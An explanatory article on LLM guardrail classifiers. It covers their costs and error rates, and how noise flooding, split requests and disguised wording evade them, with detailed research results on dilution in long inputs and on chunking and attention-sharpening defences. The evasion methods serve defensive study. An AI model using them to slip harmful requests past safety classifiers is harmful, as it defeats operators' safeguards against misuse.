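# How LLM guardrail classifiers are evaded by noise, split requests and disguised wording, and how defenders respond

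## What a guardrail classifier does and how its errors are counted

A guardrail classifier is a separate model that labels the prompts sent to a large language model (the guarded model), its answers, or both as allowed or harmful. Developers add such classifiers because the guarded model's own training to refuse harmful requests fails against some wordings. A harmful request can also get past the classifier when it is buried in harmless text, split across several messages, or worded to hide its meaning.

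Real guardrail rules concern weapons, malware, fraud or self-harm. An invented rule that forbids the assistant from giving a lemonade recipe is enough to show how the classifier works.

### One message through a guarded system

Suppose a user types "How do I make lemonade?" An input classifier reads the message before the guarded model receives it. If the classifier labels the message harmful, the system blocks it and returns a stock apology without running the guarded model. If the message passes, the guarded model writes an answer, and an output classifier reads that answer before the user does. The second check is useful because a list of lemons, sugar and water looks like a recipe even if the question looked innocent. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025) write this arrangement as Filter(LLM(Filter(P))) in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, where P is the prompt, the inner filter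 is the input check and the outer filter is the output check.

Besides allowing or blocking a request, a system can log, route or escalate it, according to *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report on an input classifier with openly published weights. In escalation, a stronger classifier or a person reviews the flagged request, and the user notices nothing unless the review confirms the flag.

The output check can also run while the guarded model is still writing. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Anthropic that scores the answer in batches of tokens (the word fragments that language models process) as they appear. It is an exchange classifier because it scores them together with the prompt.

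A guardrail can also run inside the guarded model's computation. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a systematization of research on guardrails against jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safeguards), calls the possible positions pre-processing, intra-processing and post-processing. Position is one of six dimensions in its taxonomy. The second is technique, which can be fixed rules, a statistical model or another language model. The third is the unit the guardrail examines, such as single tokens, a whole prompt or answer, or an entire conversation. The fourth is whether the guardrail is static, meaning it only inspects the input, or dynamic, meaning it also alters the input, for instance by swapping characters to try to disrupt an attack. The last two are whether the guardrail needs access to the guarded model's internals, which a customer who rents a model over the internet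 does not have, and whether it gives reasons for its verdicts. The unit of examination affects evasion most directly, because a classifier that examines one message at a time cannot detect a goal that only the conversation reveals.

### The guarded model's own refusals

The guarded model may still refuse a request for lemonade that gets past the input classifier, because developers train the model itself to decline harmful requests. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026), which sorts defences by the stage at which they act, lists this safety training separately from input guards and output guards. *HaloGuard 1.0* points out that an operator can update, calibrate and monitor a separate classifier without changing the guarded model.

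It also matters when reading jailbreak research, because many published results concern only the trained refusals. Xin and colleagues noted that earlier evaluations attacked a model alone, while deployed systems usually have filters around it. In their tests, one automated attack succeeded on 98% of harmful goals against Mistral-7B, a small open model, without a filter. When they ran the same attack's prompts and the resulting answers through Llama Guard, a classifier from Meta, it missed both the prompt and the answer in only 8% of cases. OpenAI's moderation service missed both in 28%.

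This confusion can exaggerate the effectiveness of a classifier as easily as that of an attack. Wang and colleagues report both how often attack prompts get past each guardrail and how often the attacks succeed against the guardrail and the guarded model together. They ran nine attacks on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which succeeded 23.7% of the time on average when the model had no guardrail. With an early Llama Guard checking inputs, 70.4% of the attack prompts got past the classifier, and the attacks succeeded 22.7% of the time. Someone who saw only the 22.7% figure would credit Llama Guard with refusals that came almost entirely from Llama 3. GuardReasoner, a classifier that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, let 28.0% of the prompts through and reduced the success rate to 13.5%.

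### Kinds of classifier and what they cost

The smallest separate classifiers are fine-tuned encoders. An encoder turns a text into a list of numbers in a single pass, without generating text, and a simple classification step turns those numbers into a verdict. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) instead uses a ready-made encoder and trains only the classification step. The encoder takes about 35 milliseconds per request and the fastest classification step about 2 more, with recall (the share of harmful inputs that the classifier flags) around 95%. Encoders are often limited to short inputs. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) uses BERT, an encoder from 2018, with a maximum length of 512 tokens in training, or somewhat under 400 English words.

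A second approach is to fine-tune a language model as a guardrail classifier, as Meta did for Llama Guard. *HaloGuard 1.0* comes in versions of 0.8 and 4 billion parameters, and other guards of this type commonly have 7 or 8 billion. Their delay depends heavily on how many tokens they generate. *RealGuard* (2026) found that Llama Guard 3 with 8 billion parameters took 29 milliseconds and generated about three tokens per verdict, Roblox Guard took 244 milliseconds and generated about 54 tokens, and GuardReasoner, also with 8 billion parameters, took 792 milliseconds.

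Such latency figures vary widely between papers. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) reports 50 to 90 milliseconds for classifiers of 7 to 9 billion parameters on a consumer graphics card, while *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) reports roughly 200 to 600 milliseconds for guards of 7 to 70 billion parameters. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) shows what a production team can achieve with effort. Its classifier outputs one token, allow or block, and nine in ten calls finish within about 61 milliseconds, under a target of 100. Changing a fine-tuned guard's policy also requires collecting new data and training again, as *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (2026) notes. For example, if the operator of the lemonade rule decides to forbid iced tea as well, the classifier must be retrained with iced-tea examples.

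A prompted language model avoids the retraining. The operator takes a general-purpose model, gives it written instructions for spotting harmful requests, appends the user's message and reads off the answer; forbidding iced tea then takes one more line of instructions. The price is computation. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, note that monitoring every interaction with a model as capable as the guarded one could double the cost of the service. Asking the classifier to reason step by step adds to the bill. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a prompted classifier that reasons in writing produces a variable number of tokens, while Anthropic's fine-tuned classifiers produce one token for the input check and none for the output check. Xin and colleagues measured 7.22 seconds and just under one US cent per sample for o3, an OpenAI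 reasoning model, against 0.028 seconds for Llama Guard. (Their text prints the same numbers as milliseconds, but the seconds in their table are far more plausible for a model that reasons before it answers.)

Activation probes need the fewest computing resources. A probe is a small classifier that reads the guarded model's internal states, the numbers the model already computes while processing a prompt. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* reports an added delay of about 4 milliseconds when the probe shares the guarded model's computation. For a guarded model of 3 billion parameters, *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026) reports memory use of 6.5 to 7.0 gigabytes with a probe and 8.0 to 22.8 gigabytes with a separate guard model in front. Kramár and colleagues report probes that detected one kind of misuse, cyberattacks, better than prompted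 language models did, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Only someone who runs the guarded model and can access its internal states can use a probe, and they generally have to retrain it when they replace the model.

### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

Most of these classifiers compute a score, often between 0 and 1. The operator chooses a threshold, and the system flags every input that scores above it. Two rates then describe the classifier's errors:

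- recall = harmful inputs flagged ÷ all harmful inputs
- false-positive rate = harmless inputs flagged ÷ all harmless inputs

Lowering the threshold raises both recall (the share of harmful prompts flagged) and the false-positive rate (the share of harmless prompts flagged), or at best leaves one unchanged. For the BERT classifier in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, lowering the threshold from 0.48 to 0.13 raised recall from 86% to 100% but cut precision, the share of flags that are correct, from 93% to 63%. The published accuracy figures are consistent with a test set in which half the prompts were harmful. If so, the false-positive rate rose from 6% to 59%.

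Neither recall nor the false-positive rate means much without the other. Xin and colleagues tested six filters, without jailbreaks, on 417 harmful prompts and 417 harmless prompts on matching topics. Llama Guard had a recall of 96% and a false-positive rate of 6%. Meta's PromptGuard had a recall and a false-positive rate of 100% because it flagged every prompt, so its near-perfect record against jailbreaks in the same study isn't evidence that it can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. Wang and colleagues also tested a version of PromptGuard and found it among the better guardrails on false positives. PromptGuard has separate labels for jailbreaks and injected instructions, and the two groups may have counted them differently.

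The false-positive rate also depends on which harmless inputs a tester picks. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* set the threshold of ShieldGemma, a Google classifier, so that it flagged 1% of harmless prompts, and measured recall. With ordinary instructions as the harmless set, recall was 80 to 95%. With XSTest, a collection of harmless prompts that contain alarming words, the threshold had to be higher to keep false positives at 1%, which reduced recall to between 15 and 31%.

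### Why a small error rate produces many false alarms

Harmful messages are rare in ordinary traffic, which lowers the share of flags that are correct. If 100 of 1,000,000 messages are harmful, a classifier with 90% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.1% would flag 90 harmful messages and about 1,000 harmless ones, so about 8% of its flags would be correct.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
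| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | about 1,000 | about 998,900 | 999,900 |

The classifier raises about 1,090 flags, of which 90, or roughly one in twelve, are correct. If every flag blocks a message, about a thousand people with harmless requests are refused. A human reviewer who checks every flag instead reads, on average, about twelve messages to find a harmful one.

Better recall hardly changes this. Catching all 100 harmful messages would add only ten correct flags to the same thousand false ones, whereas a tenfold cut in the false-positive rate would leave about 100 false flags beside the 90 correct ones. For the same reason, precision on a balanced test is a poor guide to precision in deployment. On such a test, 93% of the BERT classifier's flags were correct at its stricter threshold. On the million messages, its 6% false-positive rate would produce about 60,000 false flags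 and 86 correct ones, so about one flag in 700 would be correct.

Operators therefore aim for very low rates. Cunningham and colleagues set their thresholds so that a classifier flagged 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with chatbots. On Anthropic's production traffic, their final system flagged 0.05% of exchanges, compared with a refusal rate of 0.38% for the company's earlier system. These figures are shares of all traffic, because nobody has labelled every production message. When harm is this rare, the share of all traffic flagged is close to the false-positive rate (0.109% and 0.1% in the example). *HaloGuard 1.0* reports a 4.3% false-positive rate for its smaller model, but that figure comes from public benchmarks, which contain many more borderline prompts than daily traffic does.

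### Cascades

An operator can keep false alarms low and limit computation by chaining classifiers in a cascade, where a classifier that needs little computation screens everything and passes suspicious cases to a more demanding one. A false alarm at the first stage uses some extra computation but does not by itself cause a refusal, so the operator can set the first threshold low. In the two-stage version that Cunningham and colleagues tested with exchange classifiers, about 10% of traffic reached the second stage. In the example of a million messages, that would be 100,000, more than any operator could tolerate if each flag meant a refusal. The first-stage model was about a third the size of the second but accounted for some 77% of the total computation because it processed all the traffic.

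Kramár and colleagues build the cascade with two thresholds on a probe's score. The system allows messages that score below the lower threshold, flags those that score above the upper one, and consults a prompted language model only for those in between. Consulting Gemini 2.5 Flash in 8% of cases gave a lower error than using the probe or Flash alone, though the error bars are wide.

The first stage's recall limits the recall of either design, because a harmful message that the first stage clears never reaches the second. An evader therefore only has to fool the cheaper first classifier. If the first stage catches 95 of 100 harmful messages and the second catches 95% of those, the cascade catches about 90.

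### The gap between classifier and guarded model

The classifier has to check every message within a fraction of a second, so operators usually choose one that is smaller and less capable than the model it guards. It often also has a shorter input limit. *Persona Guardrail* handles this limit by refusing any prompt above a fixed length, which keeps unchecked text from reaching the guarded model but affects 2.1% of production traffic. That is 21,000 messages in a million, compared with a thousand false alarms in the worked example.

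Training data also affect how well a guardrail works. In Help Net Security's *Why security teams cannot rely solely on AI guardrails*, Peter Garraghan, chief executive of the security company Mindgard, says developers tend to fine-tune lightweight guardrails on curated datasets, while the models they protect learned from far broader text. His company studies such weaknesses and has an interest in the subject, but the point is hard to dispute. Training data may matter more than model size. In its developers' own comparison, the smaller *HaloGuard 1.0* model, with 0.8 billion parameters, scored higher on average than open guards with up to 27 billion, which they credit to the way they built the training set. Activation probes avoid part of the problem by using the guarded model's internal activations, but Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones.

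An evader who exploits this gap faces two limits. Wang and colleagues define a successful jailbreak as one where the guardrail allows the exchange and the guarded model still produces the harmful content. A message too garbled for either model to understand gets past the classifier but achieves nothing. Disguise also makes the guarded model's answers less accurate, even when the model can follow it. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 the questions of GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, in plain form and under two disguises. It answered 74.2% correctly in plain form, 49% under one disguise and 32.3% under the other. Cunningham and colleagues are not much reassured by these averages, because the spread between the two disguises suggests that attackers could find others that reduce accuracy less.

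To evade a guardrail classifier, a user needs an input that the classifier misses but the guarded model can still use. In noise flooding, a user trying to get around the lemonade rule pastes in a long gardening manual with a single line in the middle that asks for a lemonade recipe. In split intent, which researchers call a decomposition attack, the user asks in separate messages how much juice five lemons give, how much sugar dissolves in a litre of cold water, and how to balance sour and sweet in a drink. In obfuscated phrasing, the user avoids the word "lemonade" and asks how to prepare the cloudy yellow drink that children sell from a table on the pavement.

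## Noise flooding: why harmless text hides a harmful request

Suppose a guardrail classifier is meant to block requests for lemonade recipes. A gardening manual that contains one such request can get past it in two ways. In truncation, the classifier stops processing the input before the request appears. In dilution, it processes the whole manual but gives the request too little weight in the verdict. An operator can rule out truncation by checking that the input fits within the classifier's length limit. Dilution is harder to notice because the classifier has processed everything and returns a verdict in the usual form.

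### Truncation

Meta's *Prompt Guard* accepts at most 512 tokens, according to its documentation, while Gemini, Google's main language model, accepts about a million. Meta therefore recommends that developers split longer prompts and scan the parts in parallel. Without that step, the classifier might process only the table of contents of a long manual.

How a system handles inputs over the limit also matters. In 2025, Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* listed a 2,000-token limit for jailbreak detection in the company's screening service and warned that accuracy would fall above it, "but no error is returned". By August 2026, Google Cloud had raised the limit to 10,000 tokens, and a filter that found nothing in a longer input returned a code for skipped detection instead of one for "no match". By November, the documented limit was 65,536 tokens, or about 260,000 characters. The code for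 skipped detection helps only if the developer's software holds such inputs back. Software that looks only for a match would let them through.

Microsoft's *What is Azure AI Content Safety?* gives a limit of 10,000 characters and advises developers to split longer texts. According to Microsoft's *Prompt Shields*, the documentation for a preview version of its jailbreak filter, longer input produces an error. The error annoys users who submit long documents but, like the fixed length limit in *Persona Guardrail*, it keeps text the filter hasn't checked from reaching the guarded model.

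How much truncation reduces accuracy depends on where the harmful text is. *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* examines a guardrail that compares each new prompt with 50 allowed and 50 rejected examples. It makes the comparison twice, once with a language model's internal states and once with a small sentence encoder that drops everything after the first 256 tokens. The audit measures accuracy by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful input scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. On moderation prompts of more than 1,000 tokens, the encoder still reached 0.76 to 0.81, about as well as the whole guardrail did on short prompts. The harmful text ran throughout these prompts, so any 256 tokens would have worked nearly as well as any others.

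The same audit included a task in which the guardrail had to check an answer against a source passage. The passage came first, so truncation removed the question and the answer from every input longer than 1,000 tokens. The encoder performed at chance on those inputs because the text it had to check was missing. It also performed near chance on short inputs that it read in full, so truncation wasn't its only problem. A good score on long prompts that are harmful throughout is therefore poor evidence that a classifier can find one harmful line in a manual.

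### The arithmetic of averaging

Dilution is easiest to see in a classifier that scores each token and flags the input if the average score is above zero. Suppose the lemonade request has 50 tokens that each score +6, and every token of the gardening manual scores −2.

| Harmless tokens | Harmful share | Average score | Highest score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50% | +2 | +6 | flagged |
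| 150 | 25% | 0 | +6 | at the threshold |
| 5,000 | about 1% | about −1.9 | +6 | passed |

If *s* is the harmful share of the tokens, the average score is 6*s* − 2(1 − *s*), or 8*s* − 2. The request's tokens still score +6 each, but the average falls below zero once they make up less than a quarter of the input. A little over 150 tokens of gardening advice is therefore enough to hide the 50-token request.

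Some activation probes work this way. The simplest one Kramár and colleagues tested scores each token and averages the scores. They trained it on short prompts, then tested it on requests for help with cyberattacks, both alone and inserted into very long prompts of computer code. The probe missed 13.7% of the requests when they appeared alone and 99.1% when they were inserted into code.

An attention probe uses a weighted average and learns which tokens deserve more weight. The weights must add up to one, so enough harmless text can still outweigh the request. If each token of the lemonade request gets 20 times the weight of a gardening token, the average stays above zero until the manual reaches 3,000 tokens, compared with 150 without the weighting. At 5,000 tokens the average is about −0.7, and the request passes. Kramár and colleagues' attention probe missed 10.0% of short attacks and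 87.9% of long ones when they trained it on short prompts. When they included long prompts in training, it missed 1.3% of the long attacks, so detection depends on how the probe learns to weight tokens as well as on the averaging formula.

A designer could avoid the problem by using the highest token score instead of the average. A probe that did this missed 0.4% of the long attacks. But it also flagged 7.8% of long harmless prompts, compared with 0.3% of short ones, because each additional token is another chance for a harmless one to score highly.

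Averages also have an advantage when the meaning depends on the whole text. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) compares several ways of combining token scores in probes for detecting conversations with serious consequences. The mean and two weighted averages performed best, probably because the correct label often depended on every token in the conversation. The word "squeeze" followed by "lemons" might belong to a lemonade recipe or to a warning about handling fruit, and a classifier that uses only its highest-scoring token can't use the context to tell which.

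### The LongGuard benchmark

Most guardrail classifiers are language models that generate a verdict, and they don't simply average token scores. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) tested whether dilution still affects these classifiers. It adapted the "needle in a haystack" test, which hides a short passage in a long text to see whether a model can find it.

The passages came from 17 guardrail benchmarks and were already labeled safe or unsafe. Some were prompts, and others were answers paired with the prompts that had produced them. For filler, Chen and colleagues sampled 500,000 articles from English Wikipedia and cut them into chunks of at most 2,048 characters. They ran a set of guardrails on every chunk and discarded it if any guardrail flagged it as either a prompt or an answer. The filler was therefore unlikely to cause a flag on the finished input.

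They then built inputs at eight lengths, doubling from 256 to 32,768 words. They put each passage at the start, at the end, or a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through, and surrounded it with either random chunks or chunks on a related topic. This produced 30,400 inputs, and 17,600 of them contained an unsafe passage. A classifier was correct if it gave the whole input the label that the passage had on its own.

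Chen and colleagues tested 13 guardrail models in 15 configurations. Two Qwen3Guard models have a middle category, "controversial", and each appears twice, once with controversial inputs counted as unsafe (the strict setting) and once with them counted as safe.

### How far recall fell

Recall on unsafe passages fell by an average of 50.1 percentage points from the shortest inputs to the longest. The figures below are percentages for six of the guardrails and the mean of all 15 configurations.

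| Guardrail | Unsafe inputs flagged, 256 words | 4,096 words | 32,768 words | Safe inputs passed, 256 words | 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 83.7 | 81.3 | 68.9 | 81.1 | 79.9 |
| PolyGuard | 91.9 | 87.0 | 50.3 | 67.2 | 77.8 |
| GuardReasoner | 88.4 | 63.3 | 44.5 | 81.5 | 89.1 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 66.1 | 25.9 | 14.5 | 92.1 | 98.3 |
| ShieldGemma | 41.5 | 6.7 | 0.0 | 95.8 | 100.0 |
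| WildGuard | 86.4 | 13.7 | 0.1 | 83.8 | 56.9 |
| Mean of 15 configurations | 73.1 | 43.8 | 23.0 | 86.7 | 88.0 |

More than half of the average loss had occurred by 4,096 words, the length of a magazine article. Not every model declined steadily. NVIDIA's NemotronGuard V2, for example, recovered from 17% at 4,096 words to 25% at 32,768.

Accuracy on safe text barely changed on average. (The text of *LongGuard* gives a fall of 1.3 points, but the individual results imply a rise of 1.3.) This is little reassurance, because a classifier can maintain its accuracy on safe text by calling everything safe. At the longest input length, ShieldGemma labelled every input safe, including all the unsafe ones, and Llama Guard 3 came close to doing the same.

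WildGuard failed differently, in that at 32,768 words the testers' software could not read a verdict in about 40% of its outputs. Chen and colleagues counted each of these as a wrong answer, which explains why WildGuard's accuracy on safe text dropped so far. The unsafe inputs it missed, which left its recall at 0.1%, include some that it labeled "safe" and others that got no readable verdict. An operator who blocks any input without a readable verdict would catch more harmful text than the table suggests, but would also block many harmless documents.

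GPT-OSS-Safeguard, a 20-billion-parameter model from OpenAI, held up best. It lost about 5 points up to 16,384 words and another 10 at the final doubling. It is the largest model in the comparison and reasons before answering, but reasoning alone offers little protection. Two other guards that reason, GuardReasoner and a 4-billion-parameter model from NVIDIA, lost 44 and 63 points. Kramár and colleagues' results for prompted language models suggest that general capability matters. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 8.6% of short cyberattack requests and 6.1% of those in very long prompts, and the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro showed no decline either. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the smallest of the three, missed 11.4% of the short requests and 55.4% of those in very long prompts. Language models can therefore read long text without severe dilution, though the small, fast models that operators prefer as guardrails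 seem especially prone to it.

The classifiers flagged unsafe passages at the beginning or end of a prompt more often than those in the middle, and the gap grew from about 7 points at 256 words to 31 at 16,384. In answers, they did best when the passage came at the very start. Language models often have similar trouble with information in the middle of a long text. A developer who tests a guardrail only with harmful requests at the start of long documents will overestimate its recall.

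The topic of the filler mattered less, with recall 2 to 4 points higher when the filler was related to the unsafe passage. Chen and colleagues suggest that related text keeps the classifier sensitive to the subject, though one might expect a harmful passage to stand out more against unrelated text.

### Dilution or length?

Filler makes an input longer and reduces the harmful passage's share of it, and either change could explain the fall in recall. The kNNGuard audit shows that length can reduce accuracy without much dilution. Half of that guardrail compares a language model's internal state, read only at the prompt's last token, with those of reference examples. On the moderation prompts that were harmful throughout, this half's AUROC fell from 0.74 for short prompts to 0.55 for those over 1,000 tokens. The internal state changes as a prompt grows, so a long prompt no longer resembles any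 of the short reference examples, harmful or harmless. When *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* compares long prompts with longer examples instead, the AUROC rises to 0.72, so most of the loss on those prompts came from the mismatch in length.

To separate the two effects, Chen and colleagues repeated each unsafe passage until it filled the whole input. These 8,800 control inputs were as long as the ones with Wikipedia filler but contained only copies of the harmful passage, so nothing diluted it. The averages below cover the 13 models, with the Qwen3Guard models in their strict setting.

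| What fills the input | Recall at 256 words | Recall at 32,768 words | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless Wikipedia text | 76.0% | 25.1% | 50.9 |
| Copies of the harmful passage | 85.4% | 67.5% | 17.9 |

Length alone thus accounts for about 18 points of the drop, which Chen and colleagues attribute to effects such as limits on how much text a model can process and unfamiliar token positions. They estimate that dilution adds the remaining 33 points. The subtraction is rough because text that repeats itself hundreds of times is unusual in its own right. Repetition also gives the classifier hundreds of chances to detect the harm, so the control may understate how much length affects a passage that appears once. Even so, the difference is too large for length to be the main explanation.

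A second comparison leads to the same conclusion. Chen and colleagues grouped the inputs with Wikipedia filler by the unsafe passage's share of the words. The classifiers flagged 73.7% of prompts when the passage made up at least half of the words and 31.7% when it made up less than 0.5%. For answers, the figures were 83.5% and 33.6%. This comparison is weaker than the repeated-passage control because the inputs with the smallest shares were also the longest.

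### From attention to verdict

Chen and colleagues then looked inside six of the guardrails to find out how dilution changes the verdict. Their explanation has three steps.

A language model uses attention to draw on earlier tokens. Each of its many attention heads distributes weights that add up to one across the tokens it can see. When a guardrail gives its verdict, the relevant weights are those at the last token of its input. Chen and colleagues measured how much of that token's attention went to the unsafe passage, the filler and everything else, such as the guardrail's own instructions. As the inputs grew from 256 to 32,768 words, the unsafe passage's share fell by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1, while the filler's share rose. The inputs had become 128 times longer, so the models still gave the unsafe passage more attention per word than the filler, but not enough to keep the verdict unchanged.

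The loss of attention then lowers the decision score. Just before it answers, the guardrail assigns a number to each possible next token. The decision score is the number for "unsafe" minus the number for "safe", and it works like the average in the lemonade example. If the score is positive, the guardrail flags the input. All six models had lower scores on long inputs, and for several of them much of the distribution fell below zero, which changes the verdict from unsafe to safe.

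With the repeated passages, attention on harmful text was higher at 32,768 words than at 256, and the decision scores did not fall systematically. This fits the explanation, but it means the explanation can't account for the 18 points lost in the control. Models outside this group of six may have contributed to that loss.

Much of the evidence for these three steps is correlational. It comes from six models at eight input lengths, which gives 48 data points. After controlling for length, the correlation was 0.65 between attention and decision score, 0.83 between decision score and recall, and 0.56 between attention and recall. Without that control, the three quantities would be correlated simply because they all decline as inputs grow. Some other property of the models could still drive all three, and Chen and colleagues write that the correlations do not establish strict causality.

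Two interventions provide stronger evidence. At lengths of 8,192 words and above, the six guardrails flagged 47.8% of unsafe inputs. When Chen and colleagues masked the filler so that the guardrails could attend only to the unsafe passage and their own instructions, they flagged 70.2%. The same models averaged about 79% on the 256-word inputs, so removing the filler recovered most of the loss. When the same amount of random filler was left visible instead of the passage, the rate fell to 24.0%, so shortening the visible text was not enough by itself to improve detection. Even 24% is oddly high, since the only input text left visible was filtered Wikipedia text. Masking may confuse the models or may not hide the passage completely, so the exact size of the recovery is uncertain.

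In the other intervention, Chen and colleagues took the 5% of attention heads that picked out the unsafe passage most consistently across lengths and multiplied their attention to it by two, four and eight. Recall rose by 1.5, 3.8 and 6.4 points, respectively. The same change to an equal number of random heads slightly lowered recall. In each model, the 5% of heads most focused on the passage carried 28% to 52% of all the attention it received. Similar heads exist in the general-purpose models from which developers made these guardrails, and fine-tuning seems to have strengthened them without creating new ones.

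Attention to the harmful passage does affect the verdict, and these heads contribute to that effect. But even an eightfold increase recovered only about a fifth of the roughly 31 points the models had lost, much less than masking did. Either the rest of the effect comes from other heads, or the filler also interferes in ways that extra attention at the last token can't correct. The experiment also required testers to mark the harmful passage in advance, which nobody can do in a deployed system. *LongGuard* proposes remedies that need no such marking, including one that classifies a long input in pieces.

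### Other kinds of filler

Users are more likely to paste in code or a chat log than assorted encyclopedia articles, so Chen and colleagues repeated the test on the same six guardrails with three other kinds of filler.

| Filler | Recall at 256 words | 2,048 words | 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations with chatbots | 68.7% | 44.0% | 27.3% |
| Computer code | 83.7% | 66.0% | 49.0% |
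| Chinese Wikipedia | 71.7% | 51.0% | 38.7% |

Recall fell with all three fillers, by 33 to 41 points, compared with about 50 points for the same guardrails with English Wikipedia. These samples were much smaller, with around 50 unsafe passages at each length, so the differences between fillers may be due to chance. Recall was highest with code throughout, perhaps because a request in ordinary English stands out against it.

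These inputs are still synthetic, which Chen and colleagues name as the study's main limitation. The unsafe passage appears whole and in its original wording, surrounded by text that is unrelated or shares only its topic. A real user might write the request into a document where it fits, which could make it easier or harder to detect. The main test also used filler that guardrails had already approved. Real manuals, contracts and novels contain sentences that would set off a classifier, so the near-constant accuracy on safe text may not hold for them.

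Chen and colleagues also did not test whether a guarded model would have acted on the buried requests. A long document can distract that model too, so the share of harmful prompts that a classifier missed is an upper limit on the share that would have succeeded.

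## Defences that search long inputs piece by piece

If a classifier misses a harmful request because the request makes up too little of the input, the obvious remedy is to classify less text at a time. Meta and Microsoft advise developers to split long inputs to fit a length limit, but splitting also counters dilution. A 50-word lemonade request makes up 0.15% of a 32,768-word manual but 39% of a 128-word piece of it.

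### Chunks and overlapping windows

In chunked detection, the system cuts the input into pieces, runs the guardrail classifier on each piece, and flags the whole input if the classifier flags any piece. Chen and colleagues tested this with non-overlapping pieces of 64, 128, 256 and 512 words. The method needs no retraining and no access to the classifier's internals, so an operator can use it even with a classifier that another company hosts.

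Cutting the manual into 128-word pieces splits a 40-word request at a random position about 30% of the time, and each half alone may not look like a request for a recipe. Overlapping windows prevent most such splits. *HaloGuard 1.0* gives the example of a 4,096-token window that advances 2,048 tokens at a time (its stride). On a 10,000-token input, the windows start at tokens 0, 2,048, 4,096 and 6,144, so the classifier runs four times. Any passage of up to 2,048 tokens lies whole inside at least one window, but the classifier processes most of the text twice.

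A shorter stride makes the windows overlap more but requires more computation, and the operator can change the stride without retraining the classifier. Because the sliding window adds delay, *HaloGuard 1.0* recommends it mainly for asynchronous monitoring, which doesn't hold up the answer. Such monitoring can identify a user who keeps asking for lemonade recipes, but the user may already have received the first one.

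The window's length matters as well as its stride. The developers trained the classifier on inputs of at most 1,200 tokens, less than a third of a 4,096-token window. A 50-token request would make up only about 1% of that window, so some dilution remains. The technical report also mentions a 1,024-token window with a stride of 512, which is closer to the length of the training inputs.

### How false alarms accumulate

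Each additional piece gives the classifier another chance to raise a false alarm. If it wrongly flags a harmless piece with probability *p*, and its errors on *n* pieces are independent, the false-positive rate for the whole input is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The table shows this rate for *p* = 0.1%.

| Pieces | False-positive rate for the whole input |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% |

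A few long documents can therefore produce a large share of an operator's false alarms. Suppose that 10,000 of a million harmless messages fill 100 pieces each and the rest fit into one. The long messages would produce about 950 false alarms, nearly as many as the other 990,000 messages. To keep the false-alarm rate at 0.1% for a 100-piece input, the operator would need a rate of about 0.001% per piece. A threshold that strict would also miss more harmful requests.

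False alarms within one document are seldom independent. A manual on pesticides might set off the classifier in twenty places and a manual on roses in none. If each piece has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in 100 pieces is about 9.5% when the errors are independent and 0.1% when they always occur together. It can't exceed 10%, the sum of the individual rates, so the independent case is close to the worst one.

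Chen and colleagues measured the growth directly. The table gives the share of safe inputs that chunked detection flagged, averaged over six guardrails, with the number of pieces in brackets.

| Length of each piece | 256-word inputs | 4,096-word inputs | 32,768-word inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 words | 21.8% (4) | 44.3% (64) | 75.5% (512) |
| 128 words | 17.8% (2) | 35.2% (32) | 57.7% (256) |
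| 256 words | 14.2% (1) | 27.8% (16) | 45.4% (128) |
| 512 words | 14.2% (1) | 22.2% (8) | 34.9% (64) |

If each of the 128 pieces had an independent 14.2% chance of being wrongly flagged, almost every long input would have triggered a flag. The actual rate was 45.4%, probably because most pieces contained only Wikipedia text, whereas the safe passages came from guardrail benchmarks and included many borderline cases. Real documents are not pre-screened like this filler, so they could produce more false alarms than the table suggests. Longer pieces reduce false alarms but bring back some of the dilution.

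### Sharpening attention

Another remedy from Chen and colleagues leaves the input whole and sharpens the guardrail's attention. Some attention heads favour the harmful passage at every input length, but in a long input most of their attention still goes to the filler. Sharpening strengthens their existing preference for the harmful passage.

An attention head gives each token *j* a match score *s*ⱼ and converts the scores into weights. Sharpening divides each score by a temperature τ, a number below 1, before the conversion:

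weight of token *j* = exp(*s*ⱼ/τ) ÷ Σₖ exp(*s*ₖ/τ)

This raises the ratio between any two tokens' weights to the power 1/τ. Suppose a head gives each of the 50 tokens in the lemonade request 20 times the weight of each of 5,000 gardening tokens. The request receives 17% of the head's attention. Lowering the temperature τ to 0.5 increases the ratio to 400 to 1 and the request's share to 80%.

Unlike the earlier amplification experiment, sharpening doesn't require anyone to mark the harmful passage first. But if an attention head gives more weight to a harmless passage, sharpening increases that weight too. The operator also needs access to the guardrail's internals, which rules out most commercial services.

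The best settings depend on the length of the input, so Chen and colleagues built a lookup table for each guardrail and each remedy. Each table has sixteen entries, covering prompts and answers at eight lengths each. For each entry, they chose the setting with the highest F1 score on 70% of their benchmark's harmful and safe passages. F1 combines precision *P* and recall *R* as 2*PR* ÷ (*P* + *R*), so it is high only when both are high. The candidates were the four piece lengths for chunking, twelve combinations of temperature and share of heads for sharpening, and no change.

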